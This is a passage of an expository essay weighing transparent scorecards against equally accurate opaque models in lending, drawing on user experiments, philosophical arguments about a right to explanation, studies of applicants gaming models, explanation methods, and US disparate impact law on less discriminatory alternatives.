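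Seeing the curves made people slightly more likely to choose the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Being able to adjust the predictions made them clearly more likely to choose it. With 280 people split into six groups, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from seeing the curves. Still, it suggests that a lender worried about officers ignoring its model would gain more by letting them adjust the score than by showing them the formula.

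Other recent results are more favourable. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared transparent and opaque assistance for people marking brief arousals in recordings of sleep. Their F1 score, which falls when they miss arousals or mark false ones, was 18 per cent better on average with transparent assistance. The advantage was about 30 per cent when they used the software to check work they had already done, which fits the third apartment experiment, where people also formed their own view first. But the advantage was not statistically significant for the total number of arousals. According to *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), Senoner and colleagues found that transparent algorithms helped experts follow good advice and reject bad advice.

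These findings show that seeing how a model reaches its outputs can help skilled users. They are weaker evidence for using a transparent model, because software can also add explanations to an opaque one.

### Contesting a decision and changing the outcome

An applicant may benefit from a readable model even if loan officers do not. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistakes and unfairness. This interest is strongest in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and that have power over their prospects. Courts and welfare offices are clear examples, and Vredenburgh also treats credit as something people can be entitled to.

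In one of her examples, Washington, D.C. used a complex, proprietary model to decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could not find anyone to explain the results. In another, the Australian government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare benefits. The algorithm treated annual income as if it were earned evenly through the year, so someone who earned $24,000 in six months and nothing in the next six would appear to have earned $2,000 every month and to have wrongly claimed benefits while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their debt notices without knowing anything more about how the government had handled their own case.

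Knowing a simple rule can be useful, as the Australian example shows, but it is not always enough. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known they had grounds to complain.

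A readable hiring formula would have shown Behm how many points the test cost him, but not whether the test was a sensible way to choose workers. To judge that, he would have needed what Vredenburgh calls a *normative explanation*, the reasons for having the rule. She also wants institutions to provide experts free of charge, much as caseworkers help people deal with welfare offices. To contest a refusal, a loan applicant needs the lender's scorecard, the reason for each line in it, and someone to ask about it.

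A transparent model makes it easier for the people it judges to plan. Suppose a lender's scorecard has a cut-off of 100 points and an applicant has 92. She would get 12 more points if she were using less than half of her credit limit, so she can pay down her card and apply again. If she had lost the points because her oldest account was only a year old, she would know to wait. Vaassen's argument about autonomy depends on this kind of information.

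The experiments partly support this benefit. In the apartment study, people who saw the two-fact formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's output for a new apartment. An applicant makes the same kind of prediction when she works out how the lender would treat her after she pays down her card. However, Bell and colleagues found no such advantage for readable models in general. An applicant can probably use a short form with simple points, but she may get little from a longer formula or a large decision tree.

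### Whether people have a right to this

Vredenburgh holds that a right exists only if it protects a weighty interest, nothing else protects that interest equally well, and the burden on others is tolerable. She does not say that every important decision needs a readable model. To limit the burden on others, she would often let an institution decide with a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler, approximate rules. She would rule out opaque methods in some high-stakes cases, where the decision imposes harms or concerns entitlements and people have no chance to understand how to meet the criteria.

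She makes this concession so that institutions can keep the benefits of complexity, including better prediction. If a scorecard predicts equally well, the lender would need some other reason to offer approximate rules when it could offer the real ones. Her argument therefore supports a stronger claim about this lender than the one she makes about institutions in general.

Other philosophers are more sceptical. *No right to an explanation* argues that people have no right to most kinds of explanation for most decisions. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that anyone can extract useful explanations from opaque systems and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes instead. This doubt is a problem for a lender that promises to explain its opaque model, but not for one that uses the scorecard, since its explanations don't have to be extracted. Even if the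 applicant has no right to an explanation, the lender may still act wrongly by withholding one for no reason.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that the wrong lies in how the decision-maker treats a person rather than in what the person gets to know. In their view, anyone who makes an important decision about someone else owes that person proper consideration. This includes duties about what to believe and how to act, and automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate both. For instance, a lender that can't tell which facts led it to refuse an applicant may be unable to say whether those facts were good grounds for refusal.

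If Grant and colleagues are right, the applicant has a complaint even if she never asks for reasons and the scorecard would also have refused her. No experiment on users could refute this, because the claim doesn't depend on legibility improving decisions. But it assumes that someone at the lender considers the reasons. If software applies the scorecard and nobody examines its lines, the applicant gets little more consideration than she would from the opaque model.

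Courts and government agencies have another reason to prefer a readable model. In a paper announced by MINT Lab, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. The argument is stronger for a court that uses a risk score to detain someone than for one lender among many.

### The medical argument for accuracy

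The philosopher Alex John London defends accurate but opaque tools in medicine by comparing them with drugs such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. He thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it. He calls a general preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance that its benefits outweigh the risks.

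Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a more accurate tool does not necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors have to accept, interpret and act on its output. They may ignore a tool they do not understand. Sometimes they want it only to flag something suspicious, and then understanding why it did so may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

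A less accurate tool could lead to more correct decisions if more doctors use it. Suppose doctors are right in 80 per cent of cases on their own. An opaque tool is right in 90 per cent, but only 60 per cent of doctors use it. A readable tool is right in 88 per cent, and 80 per cent of doctors use it. If those who use a tool always follow it, 86.0 per cent of decisions are right with the opaque tool and 86.4 per cent with the readable one.

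The argument depends on doctors being more willing to use the readable tool. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to reject an algorithm they saw as opaque, but neither Bohlen and colleagues nor the apartment experiments found that people relied significantly more on readable models. Those participants were not doctors, so it is still unclear whether doctors would be more willing to use a readable tool. Hatherley and colleagues say only that a less accurate readable tool may lead to better health in some cases. A hospital would need a trial to find out whether its own tool does.

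London's argument doesn't settle the choice between equally accurate models. A patient might still ask for evidence that interpretability helps, and for doctors' everyday decisions that evidence is mixed. Hatherley and colleagues also mention a study of citizens' juries, in which members of the public were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other fields. Because the jurors were weighing interpretability against accuracy, their answers don't show whether they would want an interpretable model that was equally accurate.

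### Are machines held to a stricter standard than people?

Human decisions can be opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer who attributes a refusal to the applicant's "weak credit history" may really have disliked her manner. The objection is that if the law and morality tolerate this in people, it is inconsistent to demand more of a model.

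The objection works against someone who wants to replace an opaque model with a loan officer on grounds of transparency alone. But the lender in the example is choosing between two models, so the opacity of loan officers is not a reason to pick the opaque model over the readable one.

The same standard can apply to people. Suppose an employer could score job interviews either against a published list of criteria or by private impression, and both methods predicted performance equally well. Candidates could reasonably object to private impressions, for much the same reasons that the applicant objects to the opaque model. The employer can't make an interviewer's thinking readable but can choose a more open procedure. Vredenburgh applies the right she defends to human bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and her inspiration for it, Kafka's *The Trial*, is a novel about a human bureaucracy.

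### Which benefits are shown and which are assumed

The best-supported benefit of a transparent model is that people can check the model itself. In the pneumonia and New York cases, experts found serious flaws by reading models. Shorter forms also contain fewer errors at any given error rate. In the apartment experiments, people predicted the output of a very short formula better than that of an opaque model, so an applicant could plausibly use a one-page scorecard to plan her next application.

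We still only assume that loan officers, judges or doctors make better decisions because they can read a model. The evidence is mixed, and in some experiments seeing the formula made people worse at catching serious mistakes. There is somewhat better evidence that transparency helps people contest decisions. The Australian case shows that knowing a rule can help people challenge it, but none of these studies compares how often people overturn mistakes made by readable and opaque models.

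When a lender's software decides without a loan officer, the doubtful benefit to users hardly matters. The lender's analysts can still check the scorecard for flaws, and the applicant can still check her entries and see what to change. An opaque model places a real burden on her by removing these benefits, though how heavy a burden depends on whether she can understand the form and whether the lender will correct a mistake she finds.

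## Reasons given for keeping the opaque model

The lender may accept that its opaque model burdens applicants, who can't check it or see what to change, and still have a reason to keep it. Under premise 4, that reason has to outweigh the burden. Defenders of opaque models cite accuracy, trade secrets, the risk of gaming, cost, the availability of explanations and, more surprisingly, fairness.

### Accuracy first

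The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a technology policy think tank, took a common industry position when it told the FTC that accuracy typically rises with complexity, so a general requirement to use explainable models would force people to use less effective ones. It said that a self-driving car even slightly worse at telling a pedestrian from a picture of one could be very dangerous. It also cited its survey of US internet users, in which only 25 per cent agreed that a medical app's ability to explain a diagnosis matters more than whether the diagnosis is correct.

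This is a good argument for using an opaque model when it is more accurate, but premise 1 excludes that case by assuming the transparent model is equally accurate. The FICO credit data also count against the claim that complexity brings accuracy, since the most accurate model on that data was transparent.

The Center for Data Innovation argues that companies usually have strong incentives to fix flawed models, although it accepts that transparency will probably be important where market forces are weak, as in criminal justice. In lending, market forces correct some errors better than others, because a lender notices when a borrower defaults but seldom learns that someone it refused would have repaid.

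### Trade secrets

If companies had to publish their models, competitors could copy them, and nobody would have much reason to invest in better ones. This argument is strongest for future applicants, some of whom might get loans only because a company had built a better model.

Rudin objects that the vendor profits from a secret model while its mistakes harm other people. A prisoner may serve extra years because of an error in a complicated risk score, while the company that designed the score loses nothing. Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from learning why a model failed. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a proprietary model from BreezoMeter that rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin doubts that the public will ever learn what went wrong.

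A vendor's profit could justify a burden on applicants if it paid for something that benefits them. An opaque model that is no more accurate than a public scorecard doesn't give them better predictions, so the vendor would have to show that nobody would have built such an accurate model without the prospect of keeping it secret. That would be hard for the maker of COMPAS, because a free three-rule model is about as accurate. It would be easier for a company that spent years collecting records nobody else had, but even that company could publish its formula and keep the records private. A competitor could copy the current formula but would lack the data to update it.

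Lenders could also pay for transparent models through the lump sum that Rudin proposes, and she expects academics and charitable foundations to take an interest in such work. A group of lenders that paid a vendor $2 a score for 500,000 applicants a year could instead pay a developer $1 million for a public scorecard and recover the cost within a year. But credit models go out of date, so the lenders would also have to pay for regular updates.

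### Gaming

An applicant who knows the scorecard can change her behaviour to get a better credit score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should rise only when the applicant becomes a better credit risk.

Real scorecards don't always work that way. The applicant in the earlier example has 92 points, needs 100, and would gain 12 by using less than half of her credit limit. Suppose she owes $4,000 on a card with a $6,000 limit, or 67 per cent of it. If she pays off a little over $1,000, she gets the points and has less debt. But she could also ask the card company to raise her limit to $9,000. She would then be using 44 per cent and get the same points without repaying anything. The lender could prevent this by basing that line of the scorecard on the amount she owes.

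Manipulation can do serious damage. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a Colombian welfare programme in which local officials learned the eligibility formula. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

Björkegren and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders use records of mobile phone use to decide who gets small loans. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers then offered them money if the app classified them as, for example, high earners, and told some of them more than others about how it classified people. Disclosure reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23 per cent on average.

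The researchers also built models that allow for gaming. They assume that each further change in behaviour costs a person more than the last. In the simplest case, changing a behaviour by an amount d costs (c/2)d², where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. If the model pays β for each unit of change, a person gains most by choosing

d = β/c

A participant who is paid 4 shillings per text message sends 8 extra messages if c, the difficulty of changing her behaviour, is 0.5, but only one if c is 4. If everyone sent 8 extra messages, the ranking of participants would stay the same. Predictions get worse because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others, so a high score may reflect how easily someone can game the model instead of a high income.

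Björkegren and colleagues estimated these costs by paying randomly chosen participants to change particular habits. Outgoing messages and calls, for example, were easier to change than incoming ones. When the researchers gave less weight to habits that are easy to change, the loss from disclosure fell to about 8 per cent. A lender can use the same method to estimate the loss before publishing anything. These figures come from the 2020 version of the study, later revised as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026). They probably overstate the danger for a normal scorecard, since sending more texts is much easier than building a history of repaid loans.

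The lender can treat gaming as a question about accuracy. In its first test, the scorecard got 20 fewer loans right than the opaque model, and the tolerance is 50. If nobody could game the opaque model, the scorecard would no longer count as equally accurate if publishing it caused more than 30 extra errors per 10,000 applicants. But applicants may soon learn to game the opaque model too. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey from Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. Carnegie Mellon University's *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a study in which researchers modelled firms' profits with and without transparency and found both benefits and risks.

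Rudin's reply fails for fraud detection, where a lender has good reason not to publish its rule. Honest applicants have nothing to improve, and people who use stolen identities would study a published rule only to avoid detection. If they knew that the lender investigates applications with a new phone number and a recent change of address, they would use older numbers and addresses.

Preventing fraud is a reason to keep a model secret, not to make it complex. The lender could use a fraud rule that its staff and regulators can read, hide it from applicants, and have a person review each case it flags. Fraudsters might easily work out a very short rule from its results, so some added complexity may be justified too. But fraud prevention does not justify hiding how the lender judges the credit risk of people whose identity it has confirmed.

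### Cost

Building a good readable model takes more skill than running standard software for an opaque one. Rudin and colleagues point out that most university courses teach no readable methods newer than those of the 1980s and 1990s. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions the analyst's time costs less than a flawed model would. She adds that a lender using an opaque model and a separate model to explain it has to troubleshoot both.

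Whether the cost is excessive depends largely on how many people the model will be used to assess. If a specialist charges $60,000 for a scorecard that will last three years, a lender with 100,000 applicants a year would pay 20 cents per applicant, but a credit union with 200 a year would pay $100. The credit union could reasonably call this too much if no suitable public scorecard exists. But if it buys its model from a vendor with 500 similar customers, the vendor can spread the $60,000 over 300,000 applicants, again at 20 cents each, so the duty to search should fall mainly on the vendor.

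Computing is now a minor expense for credit data. Neither model is clearly easier to maintain, because both need monitoring and occasional rebuilding. To switch, a lender that already uses an opaque model would have to change its software and retrain its staff. That is a good reason to wait until the next planned rebuild, but not to keep the opaque model indefinitely.

### Explanations as a substitute

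The lender could keep its opaque model and explain each decision to the applicant. Rudin's objection, again, is that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, or it could replace the model. In September 2026, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* offered a way to measure how much an explanation leaves out:

1. Train an opaque model on three-quarters of the data.
2. Use an explanation method to draw a curve for each variable, showing how its value raises or lowers the prediction.
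3. For each new case, read the value off every curve and add the readings together, adjusting only the overall level.
4. Compare the total with the opaque model's prediction and with the actual outcome.

The researchers tried to reproduce the predictions of four kinds of opaque model on 13 public data sets by adding up values from curves based on explanations of the models. The best method, SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the individual variables, reproduced about 80 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions. To confirm that the results depended on what the explanations contained, the researchers shuffled the values within each curve. The totals then predicted the models' output worse than a constant guess would.

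The table shows how well each approach predicted the actual outcomes. The "additive spline model" is a readable model trained directly on the outcomes, with one smooth curve per variable. The other three explanation methods also produce a curve for each variable, but calculate it differently.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four) | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model | 0.900 |
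| Built from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Built from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Built from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

The researchers conclude that their results tend to count against Rudin's argument. The opaque models were more accurate than the readable ones, and the explanations conveyed nearly as much as the additive model did. On these data, a lender could gain the extra accuracy and lose little of the information the readable model would have provided.

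That conclusion depends on the gap between 0.917 and 0.900. The explanations were no more informative than the additive model, so without that gap the opaque model would have no advantage. The researchers note that summarising a model with one curve per variable loses the same information as fitting an additive model.

The gap might also be smaller with other readable models, since the comparison included neither optimised trees nor additive models with terms for pairs of variables. The data sets were small, with between 270 and 8,192 records, and many, such as those on wine quality and spam, did not involve decisions about people. The researchers left out a well-known credit data set because most of its columns had only two values, which makes curves uninformative. They did not measure whether people could understand the explanations or use them to contest a decision.

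Rudin's argument also has a gap, because an explanation can be exactly right about one person without reproducing the whole model. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change that would have reversed a decision, such as having $1,000 less debt. The lender can check this by changing the figure and running the model again. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that such explanations don't help anyone combine the score with facts the model leaves out. An accurate counterfactual is still useful, but it shows the applicant only one route to approval, when another might be easier for her, while a scorecard shows her every route. She also can't tell from the counterfactual whether the model treats debt sensibly in general.

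Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, make a stronger case for explanations, but ones given to regulators instead of applicants. They used about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. A regulator could either restrict a lender to a linear formula with a few variables, or allow boosted trees with more than 500 variables and check a short summary of the result. With no restriction, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants. The simple formula reduced this gap only to about 3.5 points and predicted considerably worse. Checking a summary of the complex model's average behaviour reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and checking a summary focused on the variables most closely related to minority status almost eliminated it.

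Blattner and colleagues also prove when this kind of check works better than a simple model. For conflicts like this one, the difference between the lender's and the regulator's preferred models must be easier to summarise than the regulator's preferred model itself. This condition fails if a short formula can already do everything the regulator wants. Their simple formula was less accurate than the trees, so premise 1 was false in their experiment. A summary that helps a regulator control a disparity also doesn't let an applicant check her own refusal.

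A lender that relies on explanations should at least test them. It could take 1,000 refused applications, make the change that each explanation recommends, and count how many the model then approves. Otherwise, applicants may be told only that two factors were important, with nothing about how the model used them or what else mattered. Rudin and colleagues describe this kind of statement as a typical result of pressure to explain a secret model.

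### When simple rules hurt a disadvantaged group

The most serious theoretical objection comes from *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018), which studies rules that sort people into a few broad categories and give everyone in a category that category's average score. Short decision trees work like this, as do rules that ignore some of the facts.

They assume that two people with the same facts are equally qualified whatever group they belong to, but that the disadvantaged group has fewer people with the better combinations of facts. They call a rule more *efficient* if the people it selects are better qualified on average, and more *equitable* if it selects a larger share from the disadvantaged group. Under these assumptions they prove two results:

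- For every such simple rule, there is a more complex one that is at least as efficient and as equitable however many people are selected, and strictly better on both counts for some number.
- If a simple rule ignores group membership, adding it makes the rule more efficient and less equitable. With the full facts, group membership would add nothing.

Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants, half from each group, and knows only whether they have a steady job and savings.

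| Facts | Chance of repaying | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 90% | 560 | 60 |
| Job only | 60% | 240 | 140 |
| Savings only | 40% | 140 | 240 |
| Neither | 20% | 60 | 560 |

The lender can make 500 loans. If it looks only at jobs, all 1,000 people with a job get the same score, 78.6 per cent, and it has to choose among them at random. The 60 disadvantaged applicants with both a job and savings have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, but because the rule doesn't use savings, only about 30 of them get loans. The next table compares this rule with three others.

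| Rule for choosing 500 borrowers | Loans to disadvantaged group | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 100 | 393 |
| Job and group | 0 | 405 |
| Job and savings | 48 | 450 |
| Job, but disadvantaged applicants with both facts go first | 126 | 397 |

The last rule does better than the first on both measures, as the first theorem implies. The second rule illustrates the other theorem. Among people with jobs, fewer of the disadvantaged group have savings, so 69 per cent of them would repay, compared with 81 per cent of the advantaged group. A lender that cares only about repayment and doesn't look at savings therefore gains by discriminating. Kleinberg and Mullainathan link this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in employers' responses to job applicants grew after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records. Employers who could no longer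 see applicants' records may have relied more on race.

Rudin and colleagues reply with their distinction between copying a fixed function and predicting noisy outcomes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan start with a true function that gives everyone's qualifications and then simplify it, whereas a real lender knows only who repaid.

This reply is right about accuracy but doesn't fully answer the objection about fairness. If the lender has enough money to approve everyone with a better than even chance of repaying, the rule based on jobs and the rule based on both facts approve the same 1,000 people, and both predict 75.5 per cent of outcomes correctly. But if the lender can make only 500 loans, the simpler rule passes over about half of the 60 well-qualified disadvantaged applicants. A lender that checks only accuracy at one cut-off could miss this difference, though comparing AUC would reveal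 it, because the simpler rule ranks people less well.

The theorem also has limits that matter for the lender. The improved rule in the example treats people with identical facts differently according to their group, which US law generally forbids in lending when the groups are defined by race or sex. If the lender uses both facts and ignores group, more of the 60 get loans (about 48), but the disadvantaged group as a whole gets fewer loans. The theorem does not cover scorecards that add up points, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether it extends to linear formulas.

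The four-row table of jobs and savings is easy to read, and it treats the 60 applicants better than the rule based on jobs alone. The problem with that rule is that it omits savings, not that it is readable. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to make a transparent model too short. To use it to defend an opaque model, a lender would have to show that the opaque model treats disadvantaged applicants better than the best readable model it could find, including longer ones.

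## What disparate impact law says about better alternatives

If any existing law requires the lender to use its scorecard, the disparate impact doctrine in US discrimination law is an obvious candidate, because it already involves comparing a practice with alternatives that would do less harm to a disadvantaged group.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two racial groups apply to the lender. The opaque model would approve 600 from the first group and 480 from the second, while the scorecard would approve 600 and 510. The second group's approval rate is therefore 80% of the first group's under the opaque model and 85% of it under the scorecard. The lender could violate disparate impact law by using the opaque model, even though neither model uses race and nobody at the lender meant to treat the groups differently.

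### The three steps

The three most important federal statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, the Fair Housing Act, which covers homes and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending. Black and colleagues describe a broadly similar procedure for disparate impact claims under all three, although federal agencies now deny that the credit statute allows such claims.

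1. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. The applicant would point to the gap between 600 and 480 approvals.
2. The defendant justifies the practice. An employer must show that it is job related and consistent with business necessity, and a lender that it "meets a legitimate business need". The lender would answer that its model predicts default.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same need with less disparate effect. The applicant would offer the scorecard.

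The third step is difficult for an applicant without access to the lender's data. Her case would be much easier to make if the lender had to show that no such alternative was available, as courts once required employers to do.

### How the burden moved to the plaintiff

The Supreme Court created disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for its better-paid jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The Court held that such a practice violates Title VII, whatever the employer intended, unless business necessity justifies it. The Court said Congress wanted to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment".

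Soon afterwards, in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.*, a federal appeals court held that an employer proves necessity only if no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. Three other appeals courts followed. The Supreme Court instead remarked in *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* (1975) that once an employer has shown that a test is related to the job, the employee may show that another test would serve the employer's interest without a similar racial effect. The Court did not need this remark to decide the case, because the tests had already failed at the second step, but the remark became the standard third step.

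In 1989 *Wards Cove v. Atonio* made it much harder for employees to win, partly by requiring more proof of an alternative. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the doctrine into Title VII. An employee can now win at the third step by showing that an alternative exists and that the employer "refuses to adopt" it. Congress did not define an alternative, but told courts to apply the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. Black and colleagues point out that the law on alternatives was unclear then.

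Some authorities still expect employers to address alternatives at the second step. The 1978 guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies make a reasonable search for alternatives part of justifying a test. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), an appeals court held that the employer's burden includes showing that other measures "could not produce the same result".

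In housing, appeals courts disagreed about who carries the burden of proof on less discriminatory alternatives. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) assigned it to the plaintiff in a 2013 regulation, partly so that neither side would have to prove a negative. Two years later, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims.

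Agencies have been less consistent about credit. In 1995 the regulator of credit unions told them that a lender would have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative was not available. Later examination procedures suggested that the plaintiff would have to prove that such an alternative was available.

The applicant's case could depend on who has the burden of proof. In the lender's second test, the scorecard was 0.3 percentage points less accurate, but the test was too small to show whether the true gap is within half a point.

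### How good the alternative must be

The plaintiff needs evidence that her alternative would reduce the disparity, because courts reject speculative alternatives. The alternative must also serve the defendant's purpose, and authorities disagree about how well it must do so.

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), Justice O'Connor wrote that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost is relevant. A majority first adopted her view in *Wards Cove*, which Congress then overrode. Black and colleagues infer that an alternative need not perform identically and that some extra cost does not rule it out, but some courts still require equal effectiveness. The table shows how the scorecard fares under several wordings of the test.

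| Wording | Who has used it | Would the scorecard qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| "Equally effective" or "equally valid" | Some recent employment rulings | Only if the court ignores a gap of 0.3 points |
| "Comparably effective" | The EEOC, in 2023 guidance | Probably |
| "Approximately equally effective" | Bank regulators, in one version of their procedures | Probably |
| Serves the same purpose with less discriminatory effect | Bank regulators, in another version | Probably |

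HUD rejected the "equally effective" standard for housing because many housing practices, such as a landlord's limit on how many people may share a flat, are hard to measure. That reason doesn't apply to a loan model, whose accuracy a lender can measure, so a court might reasonably hold the scorecard to a stricter standard than a change in a landlord's rules. But precise measurement makes it easy to reject an alternative over a difference that hardly matters to the business.

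Cost raises a similar problem. The court in *Lorillard* said that avoiding some administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice, while other courts have rejected alternatives because they were expensive. Regulators have sometimes expected lenders to give up revenue. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) investigated the finance companies of Honda and Toyota, it objected to policies that let car dealers add to a borrower's interest rate and identified three alternatives, all of which would have reduced interest income. By that standard, the lender could not reject the scorecard merely because its extra errors might cost between $3 and $15 per applicant.

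### The argument for a duty to search

For decades the third step mattered little in practice, because plaintiffs could rarely find an alternative and defendants had no reason to look. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that the abundance of equally accurate models should change this. Their argument has five parts.

1. Almost every prediction task allows many models of equal accuracy.
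2. These models approve different people, so they can produce different gaps between groups.
3. If a firm's model has a disparate impact, a model with the same accuracy and a smaller gap therefore almost always exists, unless the firm happened to choose the one with the smallest gap.
4. All three statutes, or the regulations under them, require the firm to show some kind of need or necessity.
5. A model is not necessary if the firm could have found an equally accurate, less discriminatory one with reasonable effort.

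They conclude that a firm should have to show, at the second step, that it made a reasonable search for better models before deploying its own. A firm that found a better model and rejected it would have to explain why business necessity required the more discriminatory one. The plaintiff could still use the third step to offer a model that the firm had missed.

Black and colleagues place the burden on firms because developers already train and compare many candidate models to find the most accurate one. Measuring the gap between groups for each candidate adds little work. An applicant usually has neither the data nor the money to do the same. Even the monitor of the lending platform Upstart, which had the company's cooperation, needed most of two years to identify viable alternatives, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

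To meet the duty, a firm would need procedures for collecting or inferring demographic data, measuring the disparity before and after deployment, searching for alternatives and recording why it stopped searching, and deciding when to adopt one. Black and colleagues would presume that a firm had failed in its duty if it lacked these procedures or did not disclose them.

How much the firm should spend depends on factors such as its resources, what its competitors do and how large the disparity is. It should at least make any change that pays for itself, such as buying data that reduces the disparity and improves accuracy enough to cover the price. It could not count money already spent on the discriminatory model as a cost of replacing it.

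Black and colleagues' proposal covers employment, housing and credit but not criminal justice, so it would not require a court to look for an alternative to COMPAS.

### Objections to the duty

One objection is that Congress put the defendant's justification and the plaintiff's alternative in separate provisions of Title VII, which suggests that an employer can prove necessity without discussing alternatives. Black and colleagues reply that *Albemarle* gave plaintiffs a second way to win without removing the first, and they can cite the 1978 guidelines and *Dial* in support. They acknowledge that no court had addressed their proposal when they wrote. Their reading of the 1991 Act seems possible but not obvious, and a judge who accepted every claim about equally accurate models could still reject it.

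HUD's worry about proving a negative is easier to answer. The firm would have to use its records to show that it searched reasonably, not prove that no better model exists. The stopping rule from Hays and colleagues is one way to decide when a search has gone far enough.

Another objection is that the duty makes firms pay attention to race. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Black and colleagues answer that the decision rested on the Constitution's equal protection clause, which does not apply directly to private firms. They add that a developer who compares the effects of several models is not using an applicant's race to decide their application. They concede that some techniques, such as training a model to equalise approval rates, may raise legal concerns. The lender could avoid much of this dispute if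 it chose the scorecard because its staff can read it, and then found that it also narrows the gap.

The duty may also achieve little. A model with a ratio of 0.801 instead of 0.800 is less discriminatory, but one more approval in 1,000 would hardly justify a lawsuit. Black and colleagues accept that no theory guarantees a large reduction. They expect more room for improvement where models make many errors, as the lender's do, because more errors can be redistributed between the groups.

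### When there are too few places

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a decision-maker has a fixed number of places to give out, searching among models misses most of the possible gains in fairness. If 25 qualified people apply for 10 jobs, there are about 3.3 million ways to choose 10 of them, all equally good for an employer who wants only qualified staff. Employers usually rank people by a model's prediction and take the top 10. Accurate models tend to rank people similarly, so an employer who searches among them will see only a few of these choices.

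The researchers tested this on a partly artificial version of a hospital's patient records. In one set of simulations, the hospital had places for 250 of 1,000 patients in an extra-care programme. About 320 patients qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year. The researchers trained many scorecards and neural networks, kept those almost as good as the best of their type, and gave the places to the 250 patients with the highest predictions.

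To measure discrimination, they divided the average number of illnesses among selected Black patients by the average among selected white patients. A ratio above 1 means that the selected Black patients were sicker on average, which suggests that the hospital passed over Black patients who needed care more than some of the white patients it selected. The lowest ratio they found by trying different models averaged 1.12. They then constructed a selection with the same number of qualified patients, taking the sickest first, and its ratio was 0.86.

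The models also tended to reject the same people. Between 10 and 30 per cent of the qualified patients, depending on how the researchers generated the models, got no place under any of them. Switching from one good model to another would therefore not get these patients admitted.

Jain and colleagues suggest allocating some places by lottery. In one version, the hospital gave three-quarters of its 250 places to the patients with the highest predictions and held a lottery for the remaining places among the patients ranked just below them. About 217 places went to qualified patients, compared with 218 or 219 without the lottery. The lowest ratio fell only slightly, to 1.11, but different runs of the lottery selected more varied groups of patients than most of the models did.

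These results are a good reason to look beyond the model when searching for an alternative. They are a weaker argument against the duty to search, because the selection with a ratio of 0.86 used next year's illnesses. No hospital could know those in advance, so a plaintiff who offered that selection in court would have a speculative alternative. The study also compared how sick the selected patients were, whereas disparate impact cases usually compare selection rates.

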